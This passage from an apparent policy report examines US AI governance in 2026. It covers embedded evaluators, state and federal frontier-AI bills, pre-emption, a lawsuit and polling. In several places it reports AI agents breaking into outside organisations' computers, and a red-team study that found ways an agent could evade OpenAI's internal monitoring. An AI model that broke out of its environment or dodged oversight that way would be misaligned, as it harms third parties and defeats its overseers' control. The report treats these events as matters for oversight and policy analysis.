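The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that published an impressive policy and ignored it might still score well. OpenAI, the highest scorer, later had one of the most serious known incidents. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is correct, some staff at OpenAI saw the danger, but nobody with the authority to act on their warnings was willing to. The accord's committee of directors could help if employees can reach it without going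 through the executives who dismissed their concerns.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders examine them directly. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

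OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Some evidence already suggests that this kind of access works. Before these agreements, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the system. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The researchers found this serious gap, the public learned about it, and OpenAI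 now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, without a law requiring any of this.

Some redactions are reasonable. A report that explained exactly how to evade a monitoring system could help someone do it, and a company has good reason to stop evaluators from publishing its trade secrets. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction was justified. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether they agreed with its reasons.

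Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But those supervisors work for a public agency with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away. METR's staff can report a problem but cannot order Anthropic to fix it, and they have access because Anthropic chose to give it. Evaluators who expect to need another invitation may be more reluctant to publish an embarrassing report, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

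#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

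Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about secrets, and employees can break them even with good intentions. But the dispute shows a weakness in self-policing whoever is right, because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach, chose the punishment and announced the result. An employee who later sees a danger may reasonably decide not to tell an evaluator.

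OpenAI continued to accept outside scrutiny afterwards. METR published its critical report two weeks later, and the new agreements followed in November. A law protecting employees who speak to approved evaluators would make their candour depend less on the company's goodwill.

### The case for voluntary rules

The strongest argument for voluntary rules is that companies can act quickly. Anthropic announced its embedded METR team 33 days after Amodei's essay, while the reporting rules that Biden's Commerce Department wrote were still a proposal a year after his executive order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He noted that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

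Company staff also know things that officials do not, because they see a model while it is still being trained. They can change a test the same afternoon if it misses something. A legislator writing detailed rules in 2024 might well have required tests just before release and overlooked the training runs that OpenAI later had to start monitoring. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which is easier than amending a statute.

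Amodei also argues that competition for engineers can push companies toward safety practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many engineers join Anthropic because of some safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The case of the embedded evaluators fits this account well. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer, and OpenAI had signed its agreements by November.

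One success does not show how far this can go. Giving evaluators desks and passwords is a small concession compared with holding back a profitable model for six months. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for many of the same engineers, so it had a particular reason to match the offer. A developer whose recruits and customers care less about safety would feel less pressure, and may be the one the public has most reason to worry about.

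### The critics' case

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and asks why the industry should therefore be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but thinks the public should not have to rely on it.

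This criticism is stronger than Trump's claim of a hoax because it does not require anyone to be lying. An executive can sincerely want to be careful and still have investors who expect growth, and the next chief executive may care less. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic has wavered on whether slowing down is worthwhile if other companies do not. It is also free to change its mind about embedded evaluators.

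Legal duties can make companies candid in ways that promises seldom do. In the prospectus describing its path to $2 trillion, Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have a strong reason to disclose such dangers, because investors can sue over misleading omissions. People living near a hospital that an AI agent might attack have no comparable right to a warning.

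The critics' weakest point is their assumption that government would do better. In 2026, officials restricted two models without publishing a standard, and wrote a testing framework that was still not public in October. A company's published promise is easier to check than a secret government rule. But this is an argument for better public rules, because the government can improve bad rules and no company can make its rivals keep their promises.

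Amodei does not claim that voluntary action is enough. In November he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. Anthropic began to follow some of these principles before any law required it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if that is true, someone has to make sure that everyone does their job. The accord's signatories left room for this when they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

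## Should states or Congress write the rules?

Much of the fight over AI law in Congress so far has been about which existing state laws to pre-empt, or override with a federal law on the same subject. President Trump and his allies have tried several times since 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, but Congress had passed none of their proposals by early December 2026.

Congress should write the rules for frontier models, because no state can match the federal government's expertise, classified intelligence or reach. That is a good reason to replace state rules with federal ones that are at least as strong, but not to remove state rules first and hope Congress replaces them later, or to override state laws on how landlords and employers use AI.

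### Why pre-emption became the main fight

Congress passed the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images but no general law on advanced models. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk, and other states regulated chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions. Companies that wanted fewer AI rules therefore had more reason to fight state laws than federal ones. Safety advocates had reason to defend the state laws, which contained almost all the binding duties they had won.

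In September 2026, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI but might not move quickly, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards.

Pre-emption is also the obvious basis for a bipartisan deal. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so supporters usually need both parties. Republicans who dislike state AI laws can offer federal safety duties in return for overriding them. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, the California Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept that bargain. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced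 Mythos.

### The patchwork and the gap

A developer can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. If a large state sets a strict rule on training, the developer will probably follow it everywhere, and Texans will live with a rule they had no vote on. This argument has support in both parties. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

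The cost of complying with different state laws depends on how they differ. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Separate audits would cost more. If 20 states each required their own audit at $2 million a year, the total of $40 million would be about 1% of annual AI spending for a developer that spends $3.3 billion, but 12% for one that spends $333 million. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires such an audit so far, so developers do not yet face these combined costs.

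The main reply is that state laws protect people now, before any federal law that might replace them takes effect. States also write provisions that Congress can copy. Bullock points out that Obernolte and Trahan took some of their first draft almost word for word from California's law. Legislators would have had less to borrow if Congress had blocked the states in 2025.

The patchwork argument is strongest for training and testing frontier models, which a company does once for the whole country. It is much weaker for tenant screening, because a landlord in Denver already has to follow Colorado's housing law, and a rule about the software he uses there does not bind a landlord in Dallas. Federal agencies have also largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, so overriding state laws on biased software would remove protection that the federal government no longer tries to provide.

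### Attempts to override state laws

#### The moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, says it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. The moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange. Senators tried to save it by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

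Fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. But Republican governors had opposed it too, and supporters learned from its defeat that they would have to offer something in return for a moratorium.

#### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

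A president can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has made that its central objection and has fought each federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and a conflict is hard to show when Congress has passed no general AI statute. The government can also argue that states are burdening interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for pork from other states.

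A lawsuit can still lead legislators to change a law before a judge decides the case. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one while xAI's suit against it was pending. The threat to broadband money could similarly sway poorer states, even if a court would eventually find it unlawful. The threat did not deter New York, whose governor signed a frontier AI law later that December.

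#### The March 2026 framework

The president could not override state AI laws himself, so the White House then asked Congress to do it. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 calls on Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development at all, because the White House considers such development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

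The framework leaves more to the states than the moratorium did. States could still enforce general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. They could also decide where companies build data centres and how their own police and schools use AI.

However, the White House proposed no new regulator. If Congress had followed the framework in March, California could no longer have required developers to report dangerous incidents, and no federal office would have had to collect those reports instead. The lack of a federal replacement became harder to defend a month later because of Mythos.

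### What the state frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden used, and put most duties on those with large revenues. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they would do about the danger, and how they protect the model's weights from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

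| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Passed in spring 2026; audit rules not yet in effect that July |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
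| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

These laws require less than their subject suggests. None sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop, and a company can comply with California's law by publishing very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that AI could destroy humanity.

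The definition of an incident is another weak point. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. AI models that broke into outside companies in 2026 stole data and caused disruption but did not physically hurt anyone. Developers may therefore have had no duty under California's law to report these break-ins.

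Bullock thinks Illinois's audits have a deeper problem. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and the law says only that auditors must be competent and follow accepted standards. Auditors who want repeat business will compete to cause the least trouble. A regulator could counter this with detailed rules on conflicts of interest, but the Illinois law does not explicitly authorize anyone to write them. Even if it did, he argues, Illinois has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this work.

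### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have moved the testing institute, CAISI, out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its budget. It would also have made CAISI something close to a regulator by having it license independent verification organizations. These private bodies would have inspected developers every six months and judged whether their safeguards were adequate.

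In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups also opposed it.

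#### Bullock's case for amending it

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but said that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

His first argument for a federal law is that regulators need time to prepare. AI might create serious national-security dangers within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government could handle them, but an agency needs years to hire experts and learn to regulate a complex technology. If Congress waits until the danger is obvious, officials will improvise, as they did when they blocked Anthropic's models that June. He therefore thinks even a weak agency would be worth creating early, though he concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might not make good use of it.

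Bullock's objection is to the words "specifically regulating". Some commentators thought the phrase would override only the three state frontier laws, which Bullock would consider a fair exchange. He doubts that judges would read it so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Court found that the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses too.

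A judge who reasoned the same way could strike down a state rule about selling a chatbot if the company could comply only by retraining the chatbot. Bullock expected the draft to override a Texas ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and thought several states' child-safety laws for chatbots were at risk. Trahan's own office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to disclose summaries of their training data.

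He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. States can pass AI laws much more easily than Congress can, and they might want stronger ones by 2028. The draft could leave the country with its 2026 safeguards while models kept improving. A three-year limit reduces that danger, but three years is a long time because the best models change every few months.

Bullock also found two gaps in the federal duties. The draft would have protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also did not make clear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the auditor's advice.

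### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives bigger developers more duties. Each group in the table below also has the duties of the groups above it.

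| Developer | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in three years | Let a federally licensed verifier assess its safeguards at least every six months |

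The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, which the White House accord does not require of its auditors.

Under the standard, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is sensible but very hard to apply, because experts' estimates of that risk vary so widely that two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

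Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. But the 72-hour deadline starts running only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so it would not have made Anthropic discover its January incident any sooner.

The bill also only partly addresses Bullock's question about ignored advice. A very large developer has to tell the verifier within 14 days what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier then says whether that is enough. The verifier must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But if the danger is not imminent, the bill sets no fine for declining to improve an inadequate safeguard.

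Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. That protects startups, but if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would give the commerce secretary power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The process would work as follows:

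1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must make its evidence available and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it if the danger persists.
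4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Anyone who violates an order that applies to them could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and could face ten years in prison if the violation is deliberate.

This is a clear improvement on the letter that Commerce sent Anthropic in June, because the department would have to explain itself, tell Congress within three days and publish its final orders. But companies should not expect faster treatment. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before the final one, so a developer could lose a product for 45 days without court review, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's models were under controls.

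The bill also bars the president and every agency from using other means to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might get around this by citing a different reason, such as keeping a product away from foreign military-intelligence services, which was part of the legal basis for the June letter.

#### What states would lose

The sponsors heavily revised the pre-emption clause. Under the new version, states could not impose new obligations on developers about disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits of it, or reporting incidents. They could still pass laws on children's safety and regulate how businesses use AI, including under civil-rights law. Colorado, for example, could keep regulating landlords who use screening software, as long as it imposed no duties on the developer about how to train or test the model.

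State attorneys general could request the incident reports and the verifiers' reports. They could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. California would lose part of its own law, but it could enforce a stronger federal one.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but asked for further changes, according to Capitol Releases. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor from Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could pass.

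The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower, but it never expires. The draft would have returned power to the states after three years unless Congress renewed the ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, the states would regain that power only if Congress acted again, and Congress has found it hard to act on AI at all.

A more immediate problem is that the ban on state rules has no delay, while large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish a framework and arrange an audit. Verification could start even later. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its framework requirement months before the federal one began, unless judges decided that a ban on "new" obligations spares existing laws. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that lets each state requirement continue until its federal replacement starts.

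### Anthropic's bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

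If officials had to go to court first, a judge could stop them from punishing a company they dislike, which matters after the events of June. Courts can also act within hours in an emergency. But the government would have to prove its case while the model was still in use, and the best evidence might be classified or in the company's hands. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first and defend the decision afterwards. That is safer for the public if the danger is real, but a mistaken decision would do the company more harm.

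Evaluators without licences are harder to justify. Amodei himself had called for outside evaluators a month earlier. But an evaluator that a company can choose freely, and that has no licence to lose, has good reason to please the company. Bullock makes this complaint about Illinois.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Four nonprofits turned to the courts instead on 12 November. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

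The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computers the companies' models broke into. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own words as evidence, quoting Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

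Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could count diverted resources as such a loss, so the case may survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

A freeze on all new models would be much harder to win. A judge could readily order a company to isolate its tests from the internet, because the break-ins are well documented and the order would directly address the harm. To stop all new models, a judge would have to weigh future disasters against future medicines without a statute to guide the decision. The companies could also point out that a new model may be safer than the one it replaces, as Anthropic found when it reran the break-in exercise with newer versions of Claude.

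Both sides of the pre-emption debate can cite the lawsuit. If one judge in San Francisco could halt AI development for the whole country, the case for a national standard would look much stronger. But the plaintiffs sued under a general business law because Congress had not given them a better law to use. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block such a lawsuit, since it leaves generally applicable state laws in place.

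### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model.

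The main difference is that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If federal law set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, Utah could require a report within 24 hours but could not allow a week. A federal minimum avoids the gap that pre-emption can leave, but it gives companies and many Republicans little of the uniformity they want in exchange for their support.

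Trump could also veto any bill Congress passes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards light rules that deal with the main concerns. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which Democrats could reach only with many Republican votes. Trump has sent mixed signals. He told the companies to police themselves, but he has also said he is open to more guardrails, and he signed the Take It Down Act after almost the whole House voted for it.

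If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January.

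## What does the American public want?

Safety advocates and the administration both claim to act for the public. In polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities, including most Republicans, want AI companies to meet safety standards, which supports the advocates on this point. But few voters rank AI among the country's biggest problems, and the public divides when a pollster warns that slowing down could put the United States behind. The November 2026 midterm elections are weaker evidence of public opinion on AI rules than the polls are, because voters were considering so many other issues.

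### Support for rules

Quinnipiac University published two national polls in late September 2026, soon after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for slower AI development. The first, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The second, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published the next day and surveyed all adults. It found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

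News of warnings about rogue AI agents may have raised these figures, but voters gave similar answers before the summer's break-ins. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that people polled as early as April 2025 said government and business were not doing enough about AI.

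Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI regulation than on most questions about regulation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. For *National AI Toplines* (2025), Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked likely voters what worried them more about regulating business in general. Democrats and Republicans were 34 points apart on that question, but nine points apart when the group asked the same about regulating AI.

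In the mid-September poll, 77% of Republican voters approved of how Trump was doing his job. Only 40% approved of his AI policy, but more were unsure (42%) than disapproved (18%). Many of his supporters seem to want safeguards but have not decided whether he is providing them.

Supporting rules also doesn't mean trusting the people who would write them. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. Officials who prefer light rules can fairly cite this finding. But 74% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of both may be why independent standards poll so well. Gallup found majority support for testing by independent experts, including among people who wanted the United States to keep advancing in AI.

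### Which harms worry people

Quinnipiac's September poll of adults found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The word "potentially" makes the question easy to say yes to. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could be "somewhat concerned", so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a disaster.

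Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting by themselves. The public worries more about misuse than about loss of control, which roughly matches the priorities in Trump's June 2026 testing order. But the order does not cover loss of control, which is the greater concern for a large minority.

Some polls combine these dangers in one question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by" developing weapons or blackmailing users, and 66% of registered voters said yes. Some may have pictured a terrorist using a chatbot to develop weapons, while others pictured a chatbot blackmailing its user. The examples also prompted people to think of the worst cases just before they answered.

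None of these figures measures concern about biased hiring or lending software, so they can't show whether the public shares the administration's view that disparate-impact cases deserve low priority. The nearest evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's finding that Americans thought immediate harms, including bias, were more likely than existential ones. A civil-rights group that cites the 86% for independent standards as support for bias audits is guessing what respondents had in mind, because "safety" is as ambiguous in a poll as it is in Congress.

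### How wording moves the answers

Poll results differ depending on what pollsters say the public would have to give up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which respondents preferred careful development to moving fast "to stay ahead of countries like China" by about four to one. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents split when a September 2026 Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Yet 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

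| Poll | What it asked people to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% for, 9% against |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% fast |
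| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Split |

Mentioning China alone did not change the result. In the Fox question, respondents could choose care and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. The Politico question ruled out that assumption, and Trump's voters in particular then gave weight to keeping the lead. Public opinion therefore depends partly on a factual dispute about how much a given rule would shrink the US lead. Someone who thinks a 30-day test would barely shrink it can support the test and still want to beat China.

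Poll results also depend on which alternatives people are offered. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, including a ban and no regulation, and that overriding state AI laws did worst. As an advocacy group, the institute may have chosen questions that favor its position, and few people will choose "no regulation" when offered a moderate option. But its result is consistent with those of Fox News and Quinnipiac, which don't advocate AI safeguards.

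Even when voters are asked which party would handle AI better, their answers depend on the form of the question. In April 2026, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would and 46% said Republicans, a gap too small to show a lead. In late September, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. Opinion may have shifted in those five months. But almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, while 29% of Quinnipiac's respondents saw no difference or gave no opinion. Some of Fox's respondents were probably choosing a party they hardly preferred.

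#### How much do voters care?

Voters can favour a rule without making it a priority. When Puck (2026), a news outlet, asked voters in July for the single biggest issue facing the country, 2% chose AI and 29% chose the cost of living. Adding people's second choices brought AI to 4%, level with taxes. Most of the 86% who want safety standards would therefore have been unlikely to vote against a politician for ignoring the issue.

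That low priority could change quickly if an AI incident hurt many people. A single-choice question also doesn't record concerns that people rank third or fourth, and some of the worry about jobs and prices may be about AI. Still, the gap between wide agreement and low priority helps explain how Congress could leave frontier models without a general law for so long.

### The midterm elections

AI companies and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides of the election fight over AI rules. They gave it to super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

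The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. A few rich donors decided how much each side could spend, so the spending totals don't show what the public wants.

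The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted AI rules could therefore have chosen either man, though Leading the Future could still call the result a success.

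In November, the candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in a competitive race also lost. By Sataua's count, its Republican arm and a group that favours data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

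The broader evidence does not support that reading very well. The table combines Sataua's figures with those from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for the Republican | Republican lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |
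| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Republican lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for the Republican; Leading the Future: $260,000 for the Democrat | Republican lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican lost |
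| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Republican lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for the Republican | Republican won |

Republicans lost six of these seven races. Leading the Future had backed three of the losers and Public First had backed two, so a candidate's party predicts the results much better than the AI money does.

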